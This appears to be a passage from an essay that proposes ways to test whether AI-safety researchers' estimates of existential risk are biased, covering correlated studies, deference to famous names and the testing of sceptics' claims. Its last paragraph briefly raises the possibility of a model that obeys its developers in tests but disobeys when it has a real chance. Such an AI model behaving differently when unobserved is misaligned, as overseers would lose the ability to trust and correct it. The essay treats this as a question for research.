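But suppose both studies used the same reading pack, and its author was a better writer than the sceptics. Say there is a 50% chance that the pack alone makes the second study repeat the first one's result, and that otherwise the second study works like a fresh test. The chance that the two studies agree is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the concern is justified and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is distorted. Agreement is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the concern is justified as if it is distorted.

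| Evidence | Odds that the concern is justified | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One study | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| A second study that agrees, with the same flaw | About 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A second study that agrees, fully independent | 49 to 9 | 84% |

The second study adds five percentage points instead of 14. For the same reason, many people with correlated opinions count as only a few independent opinions. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* made this point about the arguments, warning that their likelihood ratios weren't independent.

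Disagreement between the two studies would be more informative than agreement. The second can contradict the first only if the reading pack didn't decide its result, so a contradiction counts as much as an independent result would and brings the odds back to even. Running tests with different weaknesses is therefore a better use of the same money than repeating one test. For example, a study of outsiders depends on the reading material, while registered predictions depend on the choice of questions.

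### Testing the sceptics too

Every test should also include people who think the danger is small. In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. Either group could have picked up its view from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates.

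Testing one community alone can't show whether it is unusually deferential to famous names, because other groups may defer too. The finance reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment were strongly swayed by a name. Suppose a famous name raises alignment researchers' estimates of existential risk by ten percentage points, and a famous sceptic's name lowers AI company engineers' estimates by the same amount. Both groups would then be deferring, and neither could use the result against the other.

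Sceptics also make claims that need testing. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down an argument by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen into its premises. One is that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science. Another is that the case for existential risk contradicts itself, because it imagines AI systems capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail them. Researchers could show this argument to start-up founders, with Andreessen's name on only some of the copies. They could also ask him which AI behaviour would make him more worried if testers observed it in the next two years. If he couldn't name any, his confidence would fail the standard of testability he applies to others.

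The sixth test would give the same paired reports about honesty training to managers at AI companies. If the managers preferred the reassuring version, that would be a reason to discount the companies' optimism.

### What the tests can't settle

Even a complete set of results would be evidence about people, not about AI. If the alignment community did badly on all six tests, we should give its estimates much less weight, but the danger could still be real.

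A good result would also not settle whether the community is right about existential risk. Independent, fair-minded people can all be wrong if the evidence they share is misleading or nobody has done the right experiment. Before relativity, physicists had excellent reasons to trust Newton's laws, which fail at speeds close to that of light.

The tests are most useful for deciding how far to trust people whose reasoning we can't check. We need that trust less as direct evidence about AI systems improves. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore spend some of it on finding out whether a model that obeys its developers in tests still obeys them when it has a real chance to disobey, rather than spend it all on studying the alignment community.
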